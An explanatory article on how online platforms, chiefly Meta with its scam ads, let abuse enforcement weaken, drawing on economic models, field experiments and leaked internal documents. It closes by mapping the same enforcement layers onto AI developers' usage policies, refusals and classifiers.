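# Why online platforms let abuse enforcement weaken, and how to detect the same at AI developers

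## What is trust and safety enforcement, and what counts as decay?

Online companies use the term "trust and safety" for the teams, rules and systems that limit abuse by their own users and advertisers. This abuse includes spam, fraud, harassment, hate speech and the sexual exploitation of children. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, distinguishes the field from computer security. A hacker who breaks into a database makes the system do something its engineers never intended, but a fraudster can cheat people out of money by buying an ad, which is an intended use of the system.

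Enforcement means detecting breaches of a company's rules, removing content, blocking or banning accounts, and hearing appeals. Writing a rule costs little, but enforcing it requires spending on salaries and computing power, and sometimes giving up revenue. A company can reduce these costs by enforcing the rule less, without changing its text. Enforcement decay is a fall in the share of rule-breaking that the company catches and acts on, whether or not the written rule has changed.

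### One scam ad, step by step

A fraudster might submit an ad to Facebook with a doctored video in which a famous investor appears to recommend a trading app that does not exist.

Under Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, advertisers on Facebook and Instagram may not use deceptive practices to get people's money or personal information. Before an ad runs, automated tools check its images, video, text and targeting, and often the web page it leads to. The review usually takes less than 24 hours. Staff also check some ads, and Meta may ask a suspicious advertiser to go through extra verification.

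Automated checks like these typically rely on a classifier, a program that sorts ads into allowed and disallowed and attaches a probability. The company sets an action threshold, which is how certain the system must be before it acts. If the classifier puts the chance that an ad is a scam at 72%, the system rejects the ad when the threshold is 60% but lets it run when the threshold is 90%.

After a rejection, the advertiser can edit the ad and resubmit it, or ask for another review. Honest advertisers need the option of another review because the classifier will reject some of their ads by mistake. Meta may also restrict the account behind a rejected ad, which prevents it from advertising. Meta forbids restricted advertisers from returning through new accounts, but that rule also requires enforcement.

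If the ad gets through, people who see it may report it, and Meta can review it again at any time. But viewers have to recognise the scam to report it, and the people who lose money to it are those who don't recognise it.

### Why every threshold has a price

A false positive is a legitimate ad that the company blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking ads catches more scams but also creates more false positives. Suppose 10,000 ads arrive and 100 of them are scams. With the threshold at 90%, the system blocks 60 scams and 5 legitimate ads, while at 60% it blocks 90 scams and 100 legitimate ads.

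Engineers describe this tradeoff with two measures, precision and recall, which Stamos (2026) defines in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety*. Precision is the share of blocked items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system blocked. Lowering the threshold in the example raises recall from 60% to 90% and drops precision from 92% to 47%. Only about 1% of honest advertisers are blocked, but there are so many honest advertisers that they now outnumber the scammers among those blocked. Moving the threshold on the same classifier only exchanges one kind of error for the other, while a better classifier can improve both measures at once.

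The same mistakes can sound common or rare depending on what they are compared with. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, but these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company gets these numbers by checking samples of content it has removed, so they don't measure what it missed.

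In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post. "We're going to catch less bad stuff," he said, but Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*). If the change worked as he described, it was a deliberate and publicly announced case of enforcement decay by the definition above. Whether it was also a bad decision depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of error.

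### Four places where enforcement can weaken

The written rule is the easiest to watch, because companies publish it. A company can delete a prohibition or add exceptions. Some posts that used to break the rule then no longer count as breaches, so the share of breaches caught may go up while users see more of the same material. A fair comparison has to judge the periods before and after the change by the same rule, preferably the older one.

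Resources are the staff, software, computing power and money behind the rule. A cut is a reason to suspect decay but doesn't prove it, since better software can make up for fewer reviewers. Some losses are very hard to see from outside. Stamos and colleagues follow an imaginary video app through a child-exploitation case. Users send in a large number of reports, but only about 5% of those about child exploitation are valid. A manager checking a random sample of posts, including some that nobody had acted on, notices the same phrases and similar locations in videos from a dozen accounts. An investigator then ties the accounts to a single phone. If the company had cut the manager's hours for these checks, the accounts might well have stayed up, and the usual removal statistics would not have shown the problem.

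Action is what happens to a particular ad or account. It includes the threshold, the speed of review, the severity of penalties and how easily banned users can return. This layer determines whether the share of abuse caught falls or holds steady.

The company's most useful measurement is prevalence, the share of all content, ads or views that breaks the rules, which analysts estimate from a random sample. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, explained that it samples views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The estimate covers violations that people saw before the company detected or reviewed them, violations that reviewers misjudged, and violations that the company never otherwise found.

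Other numbers look similar but are much less informative. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user flagged it. This proactive rate was up from 23.6% when the company began publishing it, but the company added that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Around the same time, Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* described leaked documents in which Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed the conclusion and pointed to prevalence. The two percentages can both be correct. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, 39 of which its software found before any user flagged them, the proactive rate is 97.5% and the share of hateful messages removed is 4%.

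Prevalence is hard to estimate because violations are rare. If 0.1% of views break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten violations, but it could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) proposes sampling some items with higher probability than others, correcting for that when calculating prevalence, labelling the sample with a language model, and publishing the margin of error. The labels still need to be checked against human experts' judgments, because a change in labelling can look like a change in abuse.

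### More attacks, or weaker enforcement?

Users may meet more abuse because the company has grown lax, or because more people are attacking it. A simple formula separates the two:

abuse seen = attempts × (1 − share caught)

The formula treats everything the company catches as caught before anyone sees it. This overstates how well real companies do, but it is good enough for the purpose. Here is one starting point and two ways things could get worse.

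| | Before | Enforcement decays while attempts double | Attempts quadruple, enforcement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share caught | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Removals | 90 | 160 | 360 |
| Abuse seen | 10 | 40 | 40 |

In the middle column, removals rise from 90 to 160. The company can truthfully announce that it removed 78% more abuse than the year before, even though its users see four times as much. Removal counts alone therefore cannot show whether enforcement is healthy. The amount of abuse users see is not enough either, because it also reaches 40 in the last column, where enforcement has not decayed. Calculating the share of abuse caught requires both the number of removals and an estimate of how much got through. In the middle column, that share is 160 ÷ (160 + 40), or 80%.

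For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Without an estimate of how many scam ads ran undetected, that count is consistent with either excellent or poor enforcement.

Even good prevalence figures need interpreting. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from about 0.19% to 0.15% of views in late 2025, which Meta credited to adjustments to its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to about 0.20%, which Meta attributed to events in the world. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta had retrained the reviewers who label the samples. In the formula, the first explanation concerns the share caught, the second concerns attempts, and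 the third concerns neither. All three may well be right, but outsiders have to rely on Meta to know which explanation applies to which change. Meta also says it will start using AI to help measure prevalence, which will make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

The two halves of the formula also affect each other. Meta (2026) observed that sustained pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia coincided with operations appearing in new countries, and concluded that disruption mostly displaces such groups. If pressure drives scammers elsewhere, weaker enforcement presumably attracts them, so a platform that relaxes its enforcement should expect more attempts. A company can therefore be right that it is under heavier attack and still be partly responsible for the increase.

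### How companies built enforcement up, and then cut it

American law left most of this to the companies. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's allegedly defamatory post because it moderated its boards. As Stamos and colleagues explain, the ruling left services to choose between moderating perfectly and not moderating at all. Congress removed that dilemma in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields services from most liability for what they leave up or take down. Copyright and federal criminal law are among the exceptions.

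Enforcement grew slowly under that shield. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the professional association TSPA. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, by the law professors Citron and Waldman (2026), gives the fullest account of what came next. Danielle Citron, who advised many of the companies from the inside, added details in an interview with Jackson (2025), *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*. In 2009, she recalled, Twitter had two people working on spam and abuse. Between about 2011 and 2013, companies wrote fuller policies and began to publish them. They began investing heavily in enforcement around 2014, after harassment campaigns against women in gaming and the posting of celebrities' private nude photos. Citron gives most of the credit to advertisers who did not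 want their brands next to rape threats, though she would like to think that moral argument was the cause. By the middle of the decade, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on enforcement.

In the same interview, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, disagreed with Citron about whether Section 230 covers advertising, a question that matters for scam ads. Allen said it never protected platforms over ads, so they built ad compliance teams early. Citron replied that companies have claimed that protection in the United States, arguing that an ad is somebody else's speech.

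In its mass layoffs of November 2022, Twitter cut many of the staff who curbed prohibited content. Early in 2023, Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams* reported that Alphabet had shrunk Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, by at least a third. Citron and Waldman think the field is changing more than it is collapsing. They say broad efforts to make products safer are giving way to paperwork that satisfies regulators, and that cost-cutting alone does not explain the shift. After reviewing a draft, Jackson (2025) objected in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* that they underplay politics, and that the worst recent harms came from companies that seemed not to care about consequences, rather than from companies too focused on compliance.

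An argument about how companies organise themselves doesn't establish how much abuse now gets through. Allen's impression was that the layoffs were mostly company-wide and didn't single out safety staff, except for two groups at Meta, the partnership teams and the user researchers. The researchers asked people about their bad experiences, so their departure weakened measurement, whether or not it also weakened enforcement.

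### The same layers at an AI developer

Stamos now teaches generative AI as one more place where abuse happens, except that the product itself makes the harmful material. As a result, user reports, which platforms rely on, will catch less of the abuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing email and gets it has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. Developers therefore have to rely more on their own measurements.

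An AI developer's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may not do with its models, is the equivalent of the advertising standards. Enforcement includes training the models to refuse requests that break the rules, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and banning accounts.

| Layer | Scam ads on a platform | Misuse of an AI model | What decay would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
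| Written rule | Advertising standards | Usage policy | The developer drops a prohibition or adds exceptions |
| Resources | Reviewers, engineers, computing power | Misuse investigators, safety testers, computing power for classifiers | Use grows much faster than the staff and computing power that check it |
| Action | Rejected ads, restricted accounts | Refusals, classifier blocks, account bans | The model answers requests it used to refuse; classifiers need more certainty to block; fewer confirmed abusers lose their accounts |
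| Measurement | Prevalence in sampled views | Share of sampled conversations that break the usage policy; repeated tests with the same harmful requests | Samples shrink, labels change without explanation, or the developer stops publishing |

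## When does it pay a platform to let abuse through?

Suppose a company cares only about profit and has to decide whether to ban an advertiser that its classifier has flagged. The account brings in revenue R. With probability p it is abusive, and an abusive account costs the platform L in fines, lost users and lost advertisers. Banning the account costs the company R for certain, while keeping it costs p × L on average. So a ban pays only when

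p × L > R, which is the same as p > R/L.

A company makes the most money by banning an account when the probability that it is abusive exceeds R/L. If the account brings in $95 (R) and an abusive account costs $100 (L), the company should ban only when it is more than 95% sure. Meta reportedly required the same 95% certainty before banning advertisers for fraud. If L doubles to $200, the threshold drops to 47.5%. If L is $90, the ratio is above 100%, and the company makes more money by keeping an account it knows is fraudulent.

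Harm to victims affects this calculation only through L. Suppose the account takes $1,000 from its victims and costs the platform $100 in fines and lost business. If the platform had to bear the full $1,000, it would ban the account at 9.5% certainty instead of 95%. The best threshold for society is somewhat higher than 9.5%, because mistaken bans also hurt honest advertisers and their customers. Fines raise L, but only in proportion to how often regulators impose them, so a $10,000 fine for one abusive account in a hundred adds $100 to L.

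The rule is crude. Platforms auction ad space, so when they ban one bidder the next takes the slot, and they usually lose less than R. A company also has options besides banning or ignoring an account, such as asking for identification or capping its spending. The rule treats each account separately, although a platform known to be lax will attract more fraudsters. It also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. And a high threshold doesn't prove that a company made this calculation, since one that is merely anxious about banning honest customers would also set a high threshold.

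### Advertising and subscriptions

A hateful post brings in no direct payment. Its R is the attention it attracts and its L includes the attention it drives away, so whether it pays to leave the post up depends on how the platform turns attention into money. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models this mathematically.

Everyone in the model has a level of extremeness x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and writes posts at that level. Posting is worth αx to them, so more extreme people enjoy it more. Reading is worth up to v, but each post more extreme than the reader's level reduces that value. The platform picks a cutoff y and deletes everything above it. People whose posts would be deleted don't join.

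An advertising platform earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many users as possible. When it lowers the cutoff above which it deletes content, it loses extreme users and gains mild ones. The best cutoff is √(2v) if α is smaller than √(2v), which roughly means that users care more about reading than about posting. If they care more about posting, the platform does best by deleting nothing.

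A subscription platform also sets a fee. At the advertising platform's best cutoff, the mildest person is indifferent between joining and staying away, so any fee would keep them out. A subscription platform that moderates therefore needs a stricter cutoff, √(2v/3). But a subscription platform is less likely to moderate at all, because a fee drives away mild users and those who stay mind extreme posts less. For some values of α, the subscription platform deletes nothing while the advertising platform moderates.

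Liu and colleagues use v = 0.25 and α = 0.2 in one of their illustrations. Their formulas then give these results, where the "social planner" is an imaginary regulator who maximises the total wellbeing of users:

| | Cutoff | Share of people who join |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, no moderation | 1.00 | 47% |
| Advertising, most profitable cutoff | 0.71 | 71% |
| Social planner | 0.61 | 61% |
| Subscription, most profitable cutoff | 0.41 | 41% |

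The advertising platform keeps some people whose posts do more harm to other users than they are worth, because those people still view ads. The subscription platform removes some people who do more good than harm. But both kinds of platform are more likely than the planner to moderate at all, so in the model profit does not always push towards doing nothing.

The result about technology is more surprising, because an advertising platform can prefer a worse filter even when a better one is free. Suppose the filter deletes a post above the cutoff with probability ½ + k and a post below it with probability ½ − k, so it is perfect when k = ½. If the filter is nearly perfect, extreme users know their posts will be deleted and stay away. If it is slightly worse, some of them risk joining and only a few mild users leave, so the platform has more users in total. If the filter gets much worse, extreme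 posts drive off many mild users and revenue falls again.

An advertising platform benefits from an imperfect filter only when users don't much mind having a post deleted by mistake. If they mind a lot, it wants a perfect filter, as a subscription platform always does. But with either source of revenue, once the filter is good enough, improving it further leads the platform to relax its cutoff, and the average post becomes more extreme. So better technology won't necessarily fix the failures a company blames on immature technology, even if the technology is immature.

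The model assumes a single platform with no rivals, no fines, and no advertisers who care what their ads appear next to. It counts only harm to users, so it leaves out non-users whom a mob organises against. It also covers unpleasant opinions, not fraud. To check the model, Liu and colleagues had paid graders read the moderation policies of 103 social media platforms. The platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies, and the only two with no moderation relied mainly on subscriptions. Both findings fit the model, but they concern written rules rather than enforcement.

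### The customer who might leave

A more general reason to expect the wrong amount of enforcement comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist that improves its product can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to its marginal customers, those who almost didn't buy. The price doesn't reflect what the improvement is worth to everyone else.

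A service might have 100 customers who each pay $20. Forty would leave if the price rose, and the other sixty would pay up to $25. Better protection against abuse would be worth $1 to each of the forty and $5 to each of the sixty. With the protection, the company could charge everyone $21 and bring in an extra $100. Charging $30 would keep only the sixty and bring in $1,800, less than the current $2,000. So if the protection costs $200, the company won't provide it, even though it is worth $340 to its customers.

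If the customers closest to leaving are the ones who care most about safety, the same logic implies that a platform will provide too much protection rather than too little. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly 2003) describes a case where people value high water pressure because it would help in a fire, but don't use more water because of it. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs, a monopolist then always supplies too little pressure. Protection against scams looks similar. Most people would want it if asked, but few spend more time on Facebook because it blocked a fraud they never saw.

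Social media users give platforms their attention instead of money, but the argument still applies. Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, extended the argument to businesses that serve several groups at once, and found that a profit-maximising platform accounts for users' effects on each other only as far as those effects matter to marginal users. Tan and Wright (2018) corrected the formulas in a comment on the paper, and pointed out that the result explains the direction of a platform's incentives at the margin, not how far its prices end up from the ideal.

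Competition may not solve the problem. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models goods like software, which cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. In the model, a monopolist invests too little in its best version, and competition makes that underinvestment worse, although more customers get the best version that exists. The result may well apply to abuse classifiers, since a good one is also expensive to build and relatively cheap to copy. But the model's buyers pay money and choose between tiers, and users of a free platform do neither. A company can find out how much its marginal users care about quality by making the product worse and watching who leaves, as Google did with its search engine.

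### What happens when the toxic posts disappear

None of this settles whether abusive content gains or loses attention overall. Two field experiments tested this, and their results seem opposite at first.

In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half the participants, chosen at random and not told. The researchers set a low threshold, hiding text that at least about three in ten human raters would call toxic. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms tried to show and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

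People who saw less toxicity spent 9% less time on Facebook (1.3 minutes a day) and nearly 7% less on YouTube. Facebook offered them 27% fewer ads. Twitter lost about 6% of its ad views, but that estimate is shaky, and time on Twitter didn't change measurably. At going ad prices, the estimated loss to Facebook and Twitter was about $440 across all users over the six weeks. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites such as Reddit, so a platform that cleans up alone may lose some of its audience to a rival. Participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

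These numbers are less certain than they look. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a more cautious margin of error, the drop in overall engagement was significant only at the 10% level, though the drop on Facebook was still significant at 5%. The participants were heavy desktop users, and their feeds were filtered while their friends' feeds weren't. If a platform filtered everyone's feed, the fall in toxic posting might change the platform over months in ways that a six-week experiment with a few hundred people can't show. Still, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on an Indian platform, supports the same conclusion. Treated users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they looked at fewer posts altogether.

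People can engage more with content they dislike. In a follow-up survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, yet there was some sign that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that an advertising platform can profit from such content because it sells users' time to advertisers. A subscription platform has to offer something people are willing to pay for, so it doesn't have this incentive unless people stay mainly because everyone else is there.

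One of the same researchers, Jiménez-Durán, ran the other experiment for *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021). He collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter 66% more likely to remove a tweet within three weeks, an increase of only 1.4 percentage points. He detected no drop in activity among the people who posted the reported tweets, and they posted about as much hate as before. But the people they had replied to spent 10% more time on Twitter, or about ten minutes a week, and the effect was larger when the tweet was a real attack rather than banter between friends.

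The two results are consistent if toxic posts attract onlookers and repel the people they target. The most profitable policy is then to act on attacks that the target reports and leave other toxic posts alone, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms may do something like this. Neither experiment tested fraud, where the abuser may be paying the platform directly.

### When safety pays for itself

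Many people who work in trust and safety reject the idea that their work costs the company money. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) quotes one, from a University of Washington interview study, who called it "a profit enabler". Another said that Coca-Cola won't run an ad next to a white supremacist post. In the threshold rule, they are claiming that L is large. Jiménez-Durán's experiment supports them for the targets of abuse. The model by Liu and colleagues also supports them, since an advertising platform in it can grow from 47% of the population to 71% by moderating.

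Jackson doubts that this is enough. He points out that Meta's share price reached a record after the company loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. That is weak evidence, because investors had many other reasons to buy Meta. He is more persuasive when he argues that advertisers seem to forgive platforms. Ad prices on Twitter fell after Elon Musk took over in 2022, but by 2024 they were higher than before, according to figures that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite. They also cite research finding that advertisers are often unaware of misinformation near their ads. In workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), the 33 participating moderation professionals described business incentives that conflict with safety and lead to chronic underinvestment. These professionals have an interest in bigger safety budgets, but they have also seen how companies set them.

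The argument that safety pays depends on users or advertisers noticing when enforcement slips, and users are bad at noticing. Jiménez-Durán surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users, whose median guess was that Twitter acted on 36% of hateful tweets. The true figure was between 3.6% and 9.1%, depending on how strictly one defines hateful. He told some participants the lower number and others the higher one, then asked what payment they would accept to give up social media for a week. Both groups asked for about $34. If users don't know how much a platform enforces, and don't value it differently when they find out, the company has little reason to worry about their reaction when it enforces less.

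The argument that abuse drives away users and advertisers is strongest when the victim is a regular user who can see the abuse, knows which platform it came from and has somewhere else to go, or when a large advertiser finds its brand beside vile content. It is much weaker for scams. The victim may not discover the fraud for weeks, and may then blame the fraudster or themselves rather than the platform. Even a victim who quits costs the platform only one user's ad revenue, which may be far less than the scammer paid to reach thousands.

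## What do Meta's internal documents show about revenue and enforcement?

Meta's staff worked out how much scam ads earned the company and what it would lose by stopping them, and some of their calculations leaked. Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at Reuters, saw documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams had written over about four years, and published his findings in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes republished the stories in full after giving Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham an award for their coverage of Meta.

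The November story covers the scale of the problem and Meta's rules for dealing with it. The December stories cover advertisers in China and Meta's resistance to laws that would make it verify every advertiser. As part of that resistance, Meta cleaned up the results regulators saw when they searched its public ad library. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, disputed many of the individual claims and said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

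### How much money was at stake

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category includes illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products, though the subheading of Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* shortened it to up to 10% from scams. Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

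The 15 billion figure appears to count showings, so an ad shown to a million people counts a million times. It can't be compared with the 134 million scam ads that Stone said Meta had removed so far in 2025. If the 15 billion figure and the revenue estimate are both right, Meta earned about $1.30 for every thousand times it showed someone a high-risk scam ad.

Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on enforcement, and had later found that the true share was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He declined to give the new figure. His objection is plausible, since a broad classifier will include some honest advertisers, but nobody outside Meta can tell how far below 10.1% the corrected share was.

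The 10.1% estimate could also be too low if it counts only ads that break Meta's written rules, because some scams don't break them. In late 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% violated its policies, while the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. In April 2025, staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

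In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach to scams. Meta would concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon, rather than crack down quickly everywhere. After the meeting, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

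These targets require stricter enforcement, but they are percentages of revenue, which is growing. If Meta's revenue grew by 20% a year from 2024, 5.8% of its 2027 revenue would be about $16.5 billion, almost the same as 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. Meta could therefore meet its target and still earn about as much from banned ads as it did in 2024.

### When Meta banned an advertiser

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser for fraud only when its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Suppose the systems give 1,000 accounts a 90% probability. If the ratings are accurate, 900 of those accounts are fraudulent, and Meta lets all 900 keep advertising to avoid banning the 100 honest ones.

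Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times. Some of the biggest spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. Reuters reported no reply from Meta on the strike counts.

Allowing large advertisers more strikes can be reasonable, because they run more ads. If Meta's systems wrongly flag one ad in a thousand, a retailer that runs 100,000 ads will collect 100 strikes. A fair rule would therefore consider the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules, rather than the number. But Meta also kept some large advertisers that would have failed that test. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more.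 Meta said it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but gave no date. Reuters visited the address listed as the company's headquarters and found that the building did not exist.

Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. That year an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Horwitz checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took those two down after he asked about them.

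### Charging suspects more

Meta called higher prices like Beijing Tengze's "penalty bids". Meta sells ad space by auction, and in 2024 it began making suspected fraudsters pay more to win if they fell below its threshold for a ban.

An invented auction shows how this can work. The highest bidder wins and pays the lowest amount that would still have won. A suspected scammer bids $10 and an honest shop bids $4, so the scammer wins and pays $4. If Meta counts the suspect's bid at half its value, the $10 counts as $5, which still beats the shop's $4. But the scammer now pays $8, the smallest bid that would count as $4. Meta shows the same scam ad and earns twice as much from it.

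If the shop bids $6, the penalty works as intended. The scammer would otherwise win and pay $6, but with the penalty the scammer's bid counts as only $5, so the shop wins and pays $5. The scam ad doesn't run, and Meta earns a dollar less.

| Honest shop's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Scammer wins, pays $4 | Scammer wins, pays $8 |
| $6 | Scammer wins, pays $6 | Shop wins, pays $5 |

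The policy's overall effect on revenue depends on how often each case occurs and whether scammers lower their bids in response. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said Meta's tests in the months after it introduced the penalty showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. That is compatible with Horwitz's account, which says the higher prices offset some of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam ads.

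The penalty is probably better than charging suspected scammers the normal price. But the scammers who keep winning ad auctions now bring in more revenue, so Meta would lose more by banning them, which makes a ban less worthwhile under the R/L rule.

### The reports Meta dismissed

In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, or about 5 million a year at that rate. Staff hoped to cut that share to 75% or less.

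A recruiter for the Canadian air force lost her Facebook account to a hacker, who used it to advertise a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. She reported it to Meta several times and asked others to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former army officer who had worked with her called to say that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment.

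Stone's general answer was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That may reflect real progress, but it covers paid ads in 2024 and 2025, so it can't be compared directly with the 96% figure, which covers private messages in 2023. Reports may also have fallen because people learned that Meta ignores them and stopped sending them. Meta could rule this out by publishing the prevalence of scam ads for the same 18 months.

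### A limit on lost revenue

A revenue guardrail is an internal limit on how much revenue a company may lose through enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February 2025 document. Meta's revenue over those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million.

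The 0.15% limit covered revenue lost from blocking honest advertisers by mistake as well as from blocking scammers. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta estimated that high-risk scam ads alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had used all the revenue loss its guardrail allowed to block those ads, and Meta had lost the full price of each blocked ad, the team could have removed only about 4% of them. Yet Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from all banned ads by 2.8 percentage points during 2025, nearly 19 times the guardrail.

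Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. Meta recovers part of the lost revenue from the next bidder in the auction. Other teams could have made cuts that didn't count towards this limit. The limit may also have been flexible, as Stone said, but the manager's message shows that staff still treated it as a reason for caution.

Meta's staff also compared scam revenue with expected fines. They were certain Meta would face penalties for scam ads and expected these to reach up to $1 billion, less than two months of revenue from high-risk scam ads. In a document from November 2024, staff wrote that six months of that revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone said this was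 not company policy.

The comparison with fines leaves out any users and honest advertisers that scams drive away, so it doesn't show that tolerating scams was profitable overall. The comparison also depends on the law, since another internal analysis estimated that it could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain held the company responsible for the money people lose to scams on its platforms.

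Meta has disclosed part of this publicly. In its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, Meta states that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material. Stone pointed Reuters to these filings.

### China before, during and after the crackdown

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned ads. It believed that roughly a quarter of such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China.

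Meta set up a special team to deal with the problem, and later disbanded it.

| Period | What Meta did | Banned ads as a share of China revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | Ordinary enforcement | 19% |
| Second half of 2024 | Special anti-fraud team with stricter tools | Fell to 9% |
| By mid-2025 | Team disbanded, other measures shelved | About 16% |

This is the closest thing in the documents to an experiment, because the share of banned ads moved in the expected direction both when the team started and when it stopped. But it covers one company and one group of advertisers, Meta had no comparison group, and other things changed too.

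Scammers trying harder in 2025 could explain why the share rose from 9% to 16%, but it would be quite a coincidence. Stone said that scams were "spiking across the internet". If enforcement and legitimate advertising hadn't changed, however, spending on banned ads would have had to nearly double within months of the team's departure.

Legitimate advertising might also have shrunk, which would raise the share of banned ads. The Chinese retailers Shein and Temu were Meta's largest advertisers worldwide in mid-2024. Together they spent about $17 million a day, roughly a third of Meta's China revenue, and the documents don't treat them as part of the fraud problem. If both had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed, the share of banned ads would have risen from 9% to about 13.6%, so even that would not account for the whole increase.

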